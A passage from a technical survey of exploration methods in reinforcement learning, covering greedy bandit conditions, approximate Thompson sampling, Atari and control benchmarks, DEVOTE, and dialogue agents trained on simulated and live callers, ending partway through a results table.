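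Such an agent can get stuck if it never picks an action whose value it has underestimated. Variety among users prevents this under a condition called covariate diversity. For some $\lambda_0 > 0$ and every direction $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[X X^\top \,\mathbb{1}\{X^\top u \geq 0\}\right]\right) \geq \lambda_0$$

Any pair of estimates splits the users into two groups, one for each action. The condition requires that users in both groups vary in every feature, wherever the split falls. Each action then looks best for a fair share of users even when the estimates are wrong, and those users differ enough for the agent to correct its estimates. Bastani and colleagues proved that regret then grows only as $\log T$, the best possible rate under their assumptions.

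Most regression models break the diversity condition because they include a feature that equals 1 for every user, which represents an action's baseline appeal. If the agent badly underestimates one action's baseline, it may rate that action below the others for every user and never try it again, however much the other features vary. With more than two actions, the greedy agent succeeds only with some probability, and when it fails its regret is linear. Bastani and colleagues therefore proposed Greedy-First, which starts without exploring, tests whether its estimates are improving fast enough, and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if they aren't. Greedy-First keeps the logarithmic regret rate without requiring the diversity condition and exposes fewer users to exploration on average.

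### When the posterior is slightly wrong

The guarantees for Thompson sampling assume that the agent draws from the true posterior, but a deep agent draws from an approximation. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) found that even a small approximation error can cause a large loss in one-step problems.

In one simulation, two actions had average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the prior wrongly favoured the worse one. One agent drew from a posterior 4.5 times the correct width, and another from one 0.3 times the correct width. Both had higher regret over 100 rounds than an agent with the exact posterior. The agent with the overly wide posterior kept returning to the worse action after the data had shown which was better. The agent with the narrow posterior committed to the worse action early, so it collected little data on the better one.

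Their theorems show that both kinds of error can persist forever. The result depends on the direction of the KL divergence between the true posterior $\Pi$ and the approximation $Q$. Even if $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ never exceeds a small number $\delta$, the approximation can still choose the worse of two actions with a probability of about $1-e^{-\delta}$ in every round. With a $\delta$ of 0.01, that is about 1% of rounds, the same rate as epsilon-greedy with two actions and an epsilon of 0.02 once it has learned which action is better.

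In the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$, the error can be small even when the approximation rules out something the true posterior considers possible. If the true posterior gives a 90% chance that the worse of two actions is the better one, an approximation that drops the remaining 10% has an error of only $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$, but an agent using it never tries the better action. If results from the worse action carry no information about which action is better, neither the true posterior nor the error changes, and the agent loses the full difference between the two actions in every round.

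Random exploration can fix this second failure. Phan and colleagues let the agent pick an action uniformly at random with probability $p_t$, where $p_t$ falls to zero but its sum over all rounds is infinite, as with $p_t = 1/t$. The agent then tries every action infinitely often, so the true posterior concentrates on the best one. An approximation whose $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ stays bounded must then concentrate there too, even if the bound is large, so regret grows more slowly than $T$. Random exploration doesn't fix the first failure, where the agent already has enough data but misuses it.

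Simulations with 50 actions and 3,000 rounds agreed with this. Forced exploration at a rate of $50/t$, or about 255 random choices, reduced the regret of a five-member ensemble and of a variational approximation that treated the actions' values as independent. Bayes-by-Backprop also minimises $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$, so adding a little decaying epsilon-greedy exploration may be a sensible precaution for an agent that uses it. The theorem does not guarantee a benefit there, since it covers only one-step problems and requires the error to stay bounded, which nobody can check for a deep network.

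### What neural networks and real users break

Jin and colleagues' bonus depends on counting visits to each state. A dialogue agent whose state is a list of 268 numbers may never visit the same state twice, so it has to use an approximate uncertainty, which the proof doesn't cover. Dann and colleagues allow function approximation, but they assume that the agent's class of functions contains the true Q-function and that applying the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in it. They also assume the agent finds the best fit to all its data before every episode, whereas a DQN takes a few gradient steps on random batches, towards targets that keep changing.

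Osband and colleagues could support bootstrapped DQN only by analogy with the linear case, where the method works if the heads disagree at least as much as the correct posterior would. This condition favours too much disagreement over too little, and too much is the error that forced exploration can't correct.

The assumptions about people are just as strong. In all of these models, the environment responds to a given action with the same probabilities in every episode. This assumption fails when a regular customer learns to distrust the agent's suggestions or when fashions change. An agent whose exploration has decayed as $1/t$ has difficulty detecting such changes, because the schedule that keeps its regret logarithmic also leaves it almost no new data on the actions it has rejected.

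The proofs also depend on the agent having no effect on which users arrive. Bastani and colleagues assume that each new user is drawn independently from one fixed population. If poor early recommendations drive away people with unusual tastes, the remaining users are more alike, and the service loses the variety among users that made it safe not to explore.

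## Tests on games and control benchmarks

Because the proofs do not cover deep networks, the case for uncertainty-guided exploration in deep Q-learning rests largely on experiments, and many of the best-known ones use Atari games. The games score on very different scales, so researchers usually convert each result to a percentage of human performance:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random player}}{\text{human} - \text{random player}}$$

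Most studies report the score of the best policy an agent found, tested with learning switched off. Fewer report the reward the agent collected while learning, which is closer to regret and to what users would experience.

### Atari results from 2016 to 2018

In 2016 Osband and colleagues trained bootstrapped DQN on 49 games for 200 million frames each. The agent chose an action every four frames, which gave it 50 million decisions per game. They compared it with double DQN, a variant that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values. Double DQN explored by epsilon-greedy, with epsilon falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million decisions. Bootstrapped DQN reached human level 30% faster on average, but its best policies were no better overall. In the published table of best scores, each agent scored higher on 24 games, and they tied on one.

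On 14 of the games, Osband and colleagues also measured the reward collected during roughly the first 20 million frames. On a normalised scale, double DQN averaged 0.35 and bootstrapped DQN 0.41. A variant of bootstrapped DQN averaged 0.62, but it sometimes settled early on a worse policy. The variant explored in the same way and differed only in that its ten heads trained the shared body of the network more strongly, which amounts to a higher learning rate there. The rise from 0.41 to 0.62 therefore came from this training setting rather than better exploration.

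An ensemble can also play better simply because its members' errors partly cancel out. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2017 with an agent that followed the majority vote of ten heads and had no exploration rule at all. They compared it with bootstrapped DQN, with their upper confidence bound (UCB) agent, and with a well-tuned double DQN. Each agent played 49 games for 40 million frames, with two runs per game. The UCB agent had the highest score in 30 games, but a direct comparison with double DQN gives a different picture:

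| Agent | Games in which it outscored double DQN |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN | 19 of 49 |
| Majority vote, no exploration rule | 37 of 49 |
| Upper confidence bound | 38 of 49 |

Most of the wins over epsilon-greedy therefore required an ensemble but no exploration rule. Optimism did help, since the UCB agent outscored the voting agent in 35 games, but voting had already beaten double DQN in most of those. Optimism helped least in the five games with sparse rewards, where exploration should matter most. The UCB agent was best in two of them, the same number as the voting agent. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, the UCB agent averaged 4 points, while a human scores about 4,750.

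Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar reported much larger gains for Bayesian DQN in 2018, with a median improvement in reward of 300% over double DQN on 15 games. They scored double DQN while it was still taking random actions. In Pong, double DQN scored 18.8 with those actions and a perfect 21 when they set epsilon close to zero. Bayesian DQN reached 21 without any adjustment as its uncertainty shrank. Including random actions in the score is reasonable for a live service, because users would experience them too, but an operator could close the gap in Pong by lowering epsilon.

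Bayesian DQN also matched or beat double DQN's originally published scores on all 15 games. Those scores came from tests with almost no random actions. But the double DQN that Osband and colleagues trained in 2016 outscored Bayesian DQN on six of the 15. In Demon Attack it scored about 98,000, compared with 11,000 for Bayesian DQN. Training lengths differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that two implementations of the same baseline can differ by more than the effect being studied.

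### Why the mean and the median disagree

O'Donoghue and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the uncertainty Bellman equation. They took an ordinary DQN, replaced epsilon-greedy with Thompson sampling based on the learned uncertainties, and left the rest of the Q-learning unchanged. They tested a one-step version, which passes uncertainty back one step at a time, and an n-step version, which accumulates it over 150 steps. Another agent kept epsilon-greedy and received a bonus reward based on the local uncertainty alone. They trained on 57 games for 200 million frames, with three runs per game.

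| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with epsilon-greedy | 689 | 79 | 21 |
| DQN with epsilon-greedy and a bonus | 473 | 77 | 24 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, one-step | 776 | 95 | 26 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, n-step | 440 | 126 | 35 |

The n-step version has the highest median but the lowest mean because of a single game, Atlantis. DQN scored 28,663% of human performance there and the n-step version 6,890%. In an average over 57 games, Atlantis contributes 503 points to DQN's mean of 689, but only 121 to the n-step version's mean of 440. Without Atlantis, the means are about 189 for DQN and 325 for the n-step version.

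A skilled agent can play Atlantis almost indefinitely, so its score can dominate an average across games. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar's agent scored 3.24 million points before it reached the software's limit on episode length, and 62 million after they removed the limit. The median depends only on the middle game of the 57, so the size of the highest score does not affect it.

The median is the better summary here, and the n-step version matched or beat DQN on 51 games. But the median, like the mean, hides failures. The one-step version scored almost nothing in Freeway, where DQN reached 81% of human performance, and 10% in Enduro, where DQN reached 92%. If the games were groups of users, an operator would want to know which groups the new method served badly.

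### Bonuses for novelty

Bootstrapped DQN, the UCB agent, Bayesian DQN and the uncertainty Bellman equation all explore according to uncertainty about Q-values. Another family of methods rewards the agent for novelty, by adding a bonus $b$ to the reward from the environment:

$$r^{+}(s,a) = r(s,a) + b(s,a)$$

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two common ways to compute the novelty bonus. Count-based methods give larger bonuses for states and actions the agent has seldom met, and prediction-error methods give larger bonuses where a learned model of the environment predicts badly. Chen and colleagues object that such bonuses do not depend on the rewards, so the agent may spend its time on unfamiliar details irrelevant to its task. For example, a booking agent could earn the bonus by steering customers into unusual conversations that don't lead to a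 booking.

Novelty does help when there are no rewards to learn from. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a count-based agent scored 142 points and the UCB agent scored 4, although the count-based agent had trained five times as long. Across all 49 games, the UCB agent had the highest score in 28 and the count-based agent in ten. In an earlier test on 14 games, *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) compared a prediction-error bonus with epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration, which favours actions with higher estimated values. Agents with the bonus collected the most reward early in training on seven of the games. On the scale that Osband and colleagues later used, the best version of the bonus averaged 0.37, which was 0.08 above the paper's DQN baseline. Standard bootstrapped DQN improved on its own baseline by a similar amount,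 0.06.

Many studies that tested exploration bonuses also changed the learning algorithm. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that two influential count-based agents also learned from the full return of each episode, which greatly improves a DQN for reasons unrelated to exploration. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by testing every bonus with the same learner, a strong DQN variant called Rainbow. In these tests, the recent bonuses brought no significant improvement on *Montezuma's Revenge* or on a standard set of seven games that are hard to explore. On easier games, some of them did worse than epsilon-greedy.

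This result counts against novelty bonuses but does not directly test methods based on Q-uncertainty. Still, the comparison with a majority vote suggests similar caution about those methods. Atari also favours epsilon-greedy, because random play is enough to reveal the best move in many of the games, as Laidlaw and colleagues found when they measured effective horizons.

### Repeating the random action

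If epsilon-greedy is slow mainly because it lacks persistence, it may be possible to improve it without estimating uncertainty or novelty. Dabney and colleagues had the agent choose a random action as usual, then repeat it for a random number of steps. Many distributions of durations improved exploration across a large set of tasks, and those modelled on animal foraging worked particularly well.

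Repeating random actions can make exploration much more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent can only move left or right and must move right 20 times in a row. If it chooses at random at every step, its chance of success is about one in a million. Now suppose it repeats each randomly chosen action for $n$ steps, with probability proportional to $1/n^2$. About 3% of runs then last at least 20 steps, and half of these go right, so the first run succeeds about 1.6% of the time.

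This works because the useful sequence consists of one repeated action, as it does when walking down a corridor but not when opening a combination lock or holding a conversation. A booking agent that explored this way might ask for the date six times in a row, which would teach it little and annoy the customer more than a single irrelevant question would.

### Bayesian DQN against a tuned baseline

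*Uncertainty Based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared Bayesian DQN with an epsilon-greedy DQN on small tasks. An automatic search tuned both agents' exploration settings. Bayesian DQN then received further tuning, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

In a one-step task, the agent named handwritten digits and learned only whether each answer was right. Bayesian DQN was right 50.2% of the time near the end of training, and the five best epsilon-greedy agents averaged 52.3%. On Cart Pole, the standard pole-balancing task, Schwartz found no significant difference in average performance between the two methods. Both solved DeepSea, the diving task with a single rewarded path, on a 10-row grid, and the best Bayesian DQN runs scored over 10% higher.

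The difference was clear with 20 rows, where the epsilon-greedy agent never reached the reward in a million steps (50,000 episodes), while Bayesian DQN at its best setting reached it 16.4 times on average. Random play would reach it about once in 21 such runs, so Bayesian DQN did far better than chance. But it still did far worse than ideal Thompson sampling, which needs at most 40 episodes on average to learn the best policy. Bayesian DQN never learned to return to the reward reliably, and one likely reason is that its regression ignores uncertainty about later steps.

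Performance depended heavily on a forgetting factor $\alpha$. At each update, the agent multiplies its accumulated evidence by $1-\alpha$ before adding a new batch, so the evidence levels off at about $1/\alpha$ batches. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01 the agent can draw on about 100 batches, and with 0.9 on barely more than one, which keeps it permanently uncertain. The agent needed an $\alpha$ of 0.9 on the 20-row grid and did best with 0.01 on all the other tasks. On the digit task, agents with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 or 0.9 were still exploring on about half of their steps. An operator would therefore have to know how much exploration a task needs before choosing $\alpha$, and a wrong guess could expose users to endless exploration. Bayesian DQN did not stop exploring entirely in any of the experiments.

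### DEVOTE: three faults and their remedies

In September 2026 Diaz-Bone and colleagues investigated why value uncertainty works unevenly in deep networks. They identified three faults and combined a remedy for each in an algorithm called DEVOTE. They tested it mainly on continuous control, in which an action is a set of numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The agent can't compare every possible action, so it trains a second network, the actor, to propose actions with high values.

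#### Uncertainty that collapses away from the data

Diaz-Bone and colleagues fitted curves to a few tight clusters of points and found that ensembles became confident but wrong in the gaps between clusters. Adding the usual fixed random functions did not help, because small random networks produce almost straight lines over the range tested. Training that cancels such a line at the clusters also largely cancels it in between.

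The remedy is a random function with more waves, which they build from $m$ cosines with random frequencies $\omega_i$ and random shifts $b_i$:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\left(\omega_i^\top x + b_i\right)$$

The designer chooses a length scale $\ell$, which sets the spread of the frequencies. The values of $g$ at two points a distance $d$ apart have a correlation of $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$. With a length scale of 1, the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and only 0.01 at a distance of 3, so cancelling $g$ at one point hardly affects its value three units away.

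On eight standard datasets, the researchers measured how well each method's uncertainty separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones with large errors. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The new prior, which uses wavy functions, scored 0.84, compared with 0.75 for ordinary random functions and 0.73 for a bootstrapped ensemble. It was worse than the bootstrapped ensemble at estimating how wrong the agent would be. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the errors was 0.18 for the new prior and 0.30 for the ensemble.

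#### A random prior that leaks into the learning target

When a Q-function is the sum of a trainable network $f$ and a fixed random function $g$, the usual loss trains $f$ as if the reward were

$$\tilde{r} = r + \gamma\, g(s',a') - g(s,a)$$

If $g$ is 3 at one step and −2 at the next, and the discount factor is close to 1, then $f$ learns from a step with no reward as though the reward were about −5. This noise spreads through the value estimates from step to step.

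DEVOTE prevents this by dividing the work among three networks, each with its own loss. The base network $b$ learns the average value from the real rewards alone. The corrector $c$ learns to cancel $g$ wherever there are data. What remains, $|c+g|$, is close to zero in familiar situations and stays large in unfamiliar ones. The third network, here called $h$, predicts how much of this remainder lies ahead:

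$$L_b = \left(r + \gamma\, b(s',a') - b(s,a)\right)^2, \qquad L_c = \left(c(s,a) + g(s,a)\right)^2$$

$$L_h = \left(\gamma\left[\,|c+g|(s',a') + h(s',a')\right] - h(s,a)\right)^2$$

To test the separation, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained policy that swung up a pole and trained only the value networks. Under the ordinary loss, uncertainty was almost the same everywhere. With separate losses, uncertainty fell in states the policy often visited and stayed high elsewhere. On a simulated running cheetah, the separation helped only when the random functions were smooth enough.

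Like the uncertainty Bellman equation, the network $h$ carries uncertainty back from later steps. But DEVOTE adds magnitudes rather than variances, so it overstates uncertainty, a problem O'Donoghue and colleagues criticised in earlier bonuses. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also tried a version in which positive and negative remainders could cancel, and it explored less well, so an exaggerated signal may guide exploration better than an accurate one.

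#### Networks that lose the ability to adapt

As the agent explores, familiar places lose their bonus, so the exploring policy has to keep changing to seek out new ones. Networks that train on a moving target like this for a long time can lose their ability to change. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, a growing share of the exploring network's units became almost inactive, and the agent stayed in the part of the maze it had already seen.

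DEVOTE counters this with soft resets, which move the weights part of the way towards fresh random values $\theta_0$ at regular intervals:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\theta_0$$

The main experiments use $\lambda = 0.5$ and reset only $h$ and the exploring actor every 250,000 steps, so the agent keeps what it has learned about the task. With resets, the agent in the maze went on to explore the other corridor. Moderate resets removed nearly all the inactive units, but the agent still explored too little, so inactive units don't fully explain the lack of exploration.

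#### Results and ablations

DEVOTE acts by a form of upper confidence bound. Its exploring actor seeks actions with a high sum of base value, $h$ and $|c+g|$, and this actor makes every choice during training. Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared it with four alternatives that used the same underlying learner, soft actor-critic (SAC):

- SAC alone, which explores only through randomness in its actions.
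- Random network distillation, a novelty bonus equal to a network's error in copying a fixed random network.
- Thompson sampling with an ensemble and random prior functions.
- SOMBRL, which uses uncertainty in a learned model of the environment.

None of these is epsilon-greedy. SAC's undirected randomness is the nearest equivalent.

On three tasks without rewards, the researchers measured how much of each environment the agent visited, averaged over five runs. DEVOTE visited the most in the spiral maze and cheetah tasks, but only tied with the best alternative in DeepSea with 50 rows. SAC alone did poorly on all three tasks. Random network distillation improved on SAC in DeepSea and the cheetah task but failed in the maze. Thompson sampling did well in the maze but gained little on the other two tasks. SOMBRL beat SAC on all three.

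Two further tasks combined an easy reward with a distant goal. In one, a four-legged robot earned reward for moving towards a target, but a wall blocked the direct route. In the other, a robot arm earned reward for lifting a cube, but not for bringing it closer to its destination. An agent that followed the easy reward would get stuck on either task. DEVOTE earned the highest return on both tasks and reached the goals sooner. Random network distillation was the only other method that got the four-legged robot to its target, but it explored less than SAC alone on the arm task.

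Removing the remedies one at a time showed that their importance varied by task. Separate losses improved coverage on all three reward-free tasks. Resets mattered most in the maze, where the unexplored region kept moving. The wavy prior was important for the cheetah but made little difference in DeepSea, where each square has its own input, so almost any random function can distinguish the squares.

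DEVOTE is closely related to random network distillation, which makes it harder to separate uncertainty from novelty. Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out that random network distillation computes its bonus from the same kind of remainder as DEVOTE, but with a single random function. Neither method uses the rewards the agent has received in a situation to measure how unfamiliar that situation is. DEVOTE's success is therefore stronger evidence that it helps to carry a well-designed novelty signal back through time than that an agent needs an accurate posterior over Q-functions.

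DEVOTE also depends on its length scale, which the researchers chose separately for each environment after preliminary runs. The best value was 1 in the maze and 7.5 for the cheetah. The researchers offer no theoretical guarantees and did not test the method on images.

### What games cannot show

An agent's mistakes in Atari harm nobody, so these experiments can use long training runs that begin with random actions. Each 200-million-frame result required 50 million decisions, which would take 2.5 million conversations in a dialogue service with 20 turns per conversation. Osband and colleagues' baseline started with completely random actions and lowered its epsilon over a million decisions, equivalent to 50,000 of these conversations.

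The rewards are also a poor measure of harm. Osband and colleagues, following common practice, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so the agent treated a large loss like a small one. In DeepSea, the penalty for failing to reach the treasure is at most a hundredth of the reward for reaching it. Such small penalties favour methods that explore a lot. If each failed attempt lost a booking, the same behaviour could lose more than it gained.

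Researchers can also tune their methods in repeated trial runs, which an operator with live users cannot do. O'Donoghue and colleagues tuned the strength of their Thompson sampling this way, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues tuned their length scales.

Schwartz found no clear advantage for Bayesian DQN over epsilon-greedy on Cart Pole and the digit task. These two tasks are closer to a service with real users in one respect, because unnecessary exploration lowers the agent's reward almost immediately.

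## Dialogue agents trained on simulated users and rated by people

Exploration is harder in conversation than in most games because the reward comes late and many moves are useless. Lipton and colleagues made the best-known comparison of epsilon-greedy with uncertainty-guided exploration in this setting, using a ticket-booking agent trained entirely on simulated customers. A group at Cambridge had already trained agents on live callers, and its records allow a rough estimate of the burden that learning places on people.

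### The ticket-booking experiment

In the 2017 version of the experiment, the agent earned 40 points for a suitable booking and lost 10 for a failed dialogue and 1 for every turn. The customer was a user simulator, a program that pursues a goal such as buying tickets for a particular film that night. It made random mistakes to imitate errors in speech recognition and language understanding. Training lasted 400 rounds of 50 dialogues, or 20,000 dialogues per agent. The Bayesian agent, BBQN, explored by Thompson sampling from a Bayes-by-Backprop network.

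A variant of the experiment changed the task during training. For the first 40 rounds, the dialogues covered only essentials such as the film, the city and the date. Every ten rounds after that, a new detail such as the genre or the price became available, adding new inputs and actions, until training stopped after 200 rounds. BBQN gave the weights for each new input a mean of zero and the full spread of the prior. This made its estimates uncertain for the new detail while preserving what it had learned about the old ones. An ordinary DQN set the same weights to zero and kept no record that they were untrained.

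Lipton and colleagues then tested each trained agent on 10,000 more simulated dialogues and averaged the results of five runs:

| Agent | Success, all details from the start | Success, details added during training |
|---|---|---|
| BBQN | 50% | 69% |
| BBQN with a novelty bonus | 49% | 71% |
| DQN with a novelty bonus | 39% | 38% |
| DQN with epsilon-greedy | 27% | 35% |
| DQN with Boltzmann exploration | 27% | 24% |
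| Bootstrapped DQN | 25% | 32% |

The rows with a novelty bonus show the better of two versions, and the BBQN row shows the version that computes its targets from mean weights. BBQN booked almost twice as many tickets as the epsilon-greedy agent in both experiments. It also completed more bookings for simulated customers during training. After 20,000 training dialogues, it still failed in half of its dialogues on the full task.

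Adding random actions to BBQN's Thompson sampling did not help. The bootstrapped agent did no better than an ordinary DQN, perhaps because successful bookings were rare at first and each of its ten heads learned from only half of the data. Its heads also lacked the fixed random functions that Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018 for tasks with few rewards.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of exploration, because a Bayesian network also learns differently. Its prior penalises extreme weights, which can make training steadier. Lipton and colleagues tried to compensate by giving the DQNs dropout during training, and they tuned the shared settings on the ordinary DQN. But none of the nine agents they compared combined a Bayesian network with exploration that ignored its uncertainty. In a similar control on Atari, an ensemble with no exploration rule beat epsilon-greedy on most games.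 Some of BBQN's lead may therefore come from how the network learns rather than how it explores.

### Replay buffer spiking

Before training each of these agents, Lipton and colleagues filled the replay buffer with 100 dialogues from a simple rule-based agent. That agent succeeded 18.3% of the time, so about 18 of the dialogues ended in a booking. They call this replay buffer spiking. Without it, no agent in either experiment, including BBQN, made a single booking.

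In the 2016 version of the task, where failure earned 0, Lipton and colleagues found that networks trained without seeded dialogues learned a value of 0 for every action in every state. The later penalty of 1 per turn does not solve this problem, because if every dialogue fails, the best policy the agent can learn from its data is to fail quickly.

Lipton and colleagues found that a single successful dialogue in the replay buffer could be enough for a Q-learner to start learning, because it gives training a high value to pass back to earlier moves. The learner finds out from the rule-based agent's dialogues that a large reward exists and roughly where, without copying that agent's mediocre behavior. With 1,000 seeded dialogues, BBQN learned quickly but ended up worse than with 100, and they suggest discarding the seeded dialogues once the agent reaches some level of performance.

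BBQN failed to find the first booking partly because, before training, it is equally uncertain about all 39 actions, so it explores no better than at random. It also doesn't meet two requirements for deep exploration, because it draws new weights at every turn and its best version leaves uncertainty out of its training targets. The failure is evidence against this form of Thompson sampling, but not against every agent that uses uncertainty. An agent with better deep exploration might find a booking without help, but it would still have to fail with many customers first.

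Spiking is the easier solution for an operator because many services already have logs from a scripted system or human staff, and can take a few dozen successful dialogues from them without involving more customers. If the operator had to collect new dialogues with a rule-based agent as weak as this one, about 82 of the 100 customers would leave without a ticket.

### What the human raters met

Lipton and colleagues also tested their agents on people recruited from their own institutions. Each person received a goal, talked to one of six agents chosen at random, and rated the conversation from 1 to 5. The test produced 398 dialogues, or about 66 per agent. On the full task, BBQN had a significantly higher success rate and better ratings than the DQN. In the variant with added details, the researchers tested a DQN and a BBQN from round 40, when both succeeded about 45% of the time in simulation,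 and another pair from round 200. With people, the two agents from round 40 did not differ significantly, but BBQN was significantly better than the DQN in the pair from round 200.

This result is good evidence that BBQN's advantage was not limited to the simulator. It doesn't show how exploration affects real users, because everyone talked to an agent that had finished training or was frozen partway through. The irrelevant questions and premature goodbyes of exploration occurred earlier, in conversations with simulated customers. Measuring their effect on people would require letting an agent learn from conversations with them.

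### Learning from live callers

*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) described an agent that gave telephone callers information about restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. It started from a random policy and updated itself after every call. Over 24 days, 252 paid workers made 2,960 calls with assigned tasks, such as finding a pub that allowed children and had a television. At the end of each call, they pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. The agent earned 20 points for a success and lost 1 point for each turn.

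The agent used a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a formula called the kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. If the agent learns that confirming the area works well when it is 60% sure what the caller said, it can use the kernel to predict a similar result at 65%. This helps it learn more from a few hundred calls.

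The learning algorithm, GP-SARSA, treats each reward as evidence about the difference between two consecutive Q-values:

$$r = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, Q(s',a') + \text{noise}$$

Here $a'$ is the action the agent actually took next, not the best one available. Suppose both Q-values start with a variance of 16 and are independent, the discount factor is 1, and there is no noise. One observed reward reduces the variance of $Q(s,a)$ only to

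$$16 - \frac{16^2}{16+16} = 8$$

because the agent can't tell how much of the reward reflects the earlier value and how much the later one. If the next step ends the call and its reward reveals the later value, both variances fall to zero. The Gaussian process therefore carries uncertainty back from later steps, which last-layer regression on Bellman targets does not do.

The agent chose among its 11 actions by Thompson sampling, with a separate draw for each action. Gašić and colleagues rejected epsilon-greedy for live use because it can pick actions already known to be bad. In their simulations, Thompson sampling gave less variable rewards during learning than a rule that sometimes took the most uncertain action regardless of its estimated value.

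Callers still had trouble at first. In one early call, someone looking for a pub with a television asked whether the suggested pub allowed children, and the system gave the pub's phone number. The caller asked again without getting an answer, then tried to say goodbye, and the system confirmed a search for a French restaurant. After 680 calls, the agent's success rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy trained on a simulator.

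The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many more calls failed because of exploration. Callers judged 76.9% of all calls during learning successful, compared with 85.7% of calls to the simulator-trained policy and 36.3% of calls to a random one. Over 2,960 calls, the 8.8 percentage point gap between learning and the simulator-trained policy comes to about 260 additional failures. Some of these may be due to worse speech recognition during the learning period, and the callers were paid to look for restaurants they didn't intend to visit. The main limitation is that no live caller talked to an epsilon-greedy agent, so the trial shows that learning from people was feasible but not that sampling led to fewer failed calls than epsilon-greedy would have.

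The closest comparison is a simulation in the group's next study, *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013), which used a richer state of 129 features and 16 actions. Sampling earned clearly more reward than epsilon-greedy during training, but was only slightly better once training ended and exploration was switched off. In *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*, Gašić and Young (2014) attribute the difference to epsilon-greedy's random actions and warn that poor early service may make users unwilling to continue. A lower epsilon might have narrowed the gap. Even so, users benefited during learning, while the final policy, which benchmarks usually measure, hardly changed.

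The advantage required some tuning. The agent learned quickly with the posterior's own variances but settled on a worse policy, so the researchers tripled the standard deviations. They found this factor by running the simulator repeatedly.

They then trained the agent on live calls and tested the policy it had learned from 1,000 of them on another 410. It succeeded in 96.8% of the test calls, compared with 93.5% for a policy trained on 10,000 simulated dialogues and 91.2% for one trained on 100,000. The difference between the two simulator-trained policies is within the margin of error, but it may mean that the longer training taught the agent habits that worked only with the simulator. Training on live calls also meant that early callers had to deal with the agent's mistakes while it was learning.

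### Callers who rate failures as successes

The 2011 agent's success rate rose and fell over a cycle of about 1,500 calls instead of continuing to improve. After about the 1,500th call, the callers' ratings diverged from an objective check of whether the system had given all the required information. Gašić and colleagues traced the problem to the ratings. When the random policy failed to complete a task, 26% of callers still rated the call a success, compared with 57% for the learning agent and 68% for the simulator-trained policy. Callers could easily recognize obvious nonsense as a failure, but they often missed or forgave the mistakes of a system that sounded competent.

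Wrong ratings harmed learning more than misheard words did. In simulation, reversing or corrupting the reward in 30% of dialogues lowered success more than random errors in the user's input at rates of up to 50%. In the 2013 trial, Gašić and colleagues therefore trained the agent only on calls in which the rating agreed with the objective check, 1,081 of the first 1,274, and its success rate rose smoothly. The check was possible because the researchers had assigned each task. The operators of a real service don't know what their customers wanted, and Gašić and Young concede that their training procedure would not be possible in a real application.

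### Can a neural network match the Gaussian process?

Gaussian processes need more computing resources as data accumulate. When Lipton and colleagues tried one on the ticket-booking task, its memory use grew with the square of the amount of data and became unmanageable by the tenth round, after 500 dialogues. They also cited an earlier comparison in which deep Q-learning outperformed GP-SARSA, but such comparisons can be unfair. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* (2018) notes that in one test where a neural network did better, GP-SARSA had not used its uncertainty estimates.

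In *Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić (2017) trained several deep Q-learners and GP-SARSA on a simulated restaurant service with 14 actions, averaging three runs of each. Only the Bayes-by-Backprop agent came close to GP-SARSA in both learning speed and final success. Standard dropout, dropout with a self-tuning rate, and a bootstrapped DQN learned no faster than epsilon-greedy. Changing how Bayes-by-Backprop measures its distance from the posterior did not help either.

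These failures fit the known weaknesses of the methods. The spread of dropout's predictions need not narrow with experience, and the bootstrapped heads all learned from the same data and differed only in their starting weights. Bootstrapping had done well on tasks that need deep exploration, but it failed in both dialogue studies.

Tegho and colleagues also trained the agents with errors in 15% of the user's input and tested them with errors in 45%. GP-SARSA did best, with Bayes-by-Backprop a close second. Of the other agents, only the ordinary DQN caught up by the end of training. The researchers attribute part of Bayes-by-Backprop's stability to its prior, which is some evidence that exploration does not explain all of its lead over a DQN.

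Later figures make it harder to generalise from Bayes-by-Backprop to other noisy networks. In *DyBBT*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reproduce results for three DQNs on simulated booking tasks. One of them is a noisy network, which adds random noise of a learned size to its weights but has no prior and does not try to represent a posterior. The final success rates were:

| Agent | Cinema | Restaurant | Taxi |
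|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, epsilon of 0 | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| DQN, epsilon of 0.05 | 77% | 57% | 67% |
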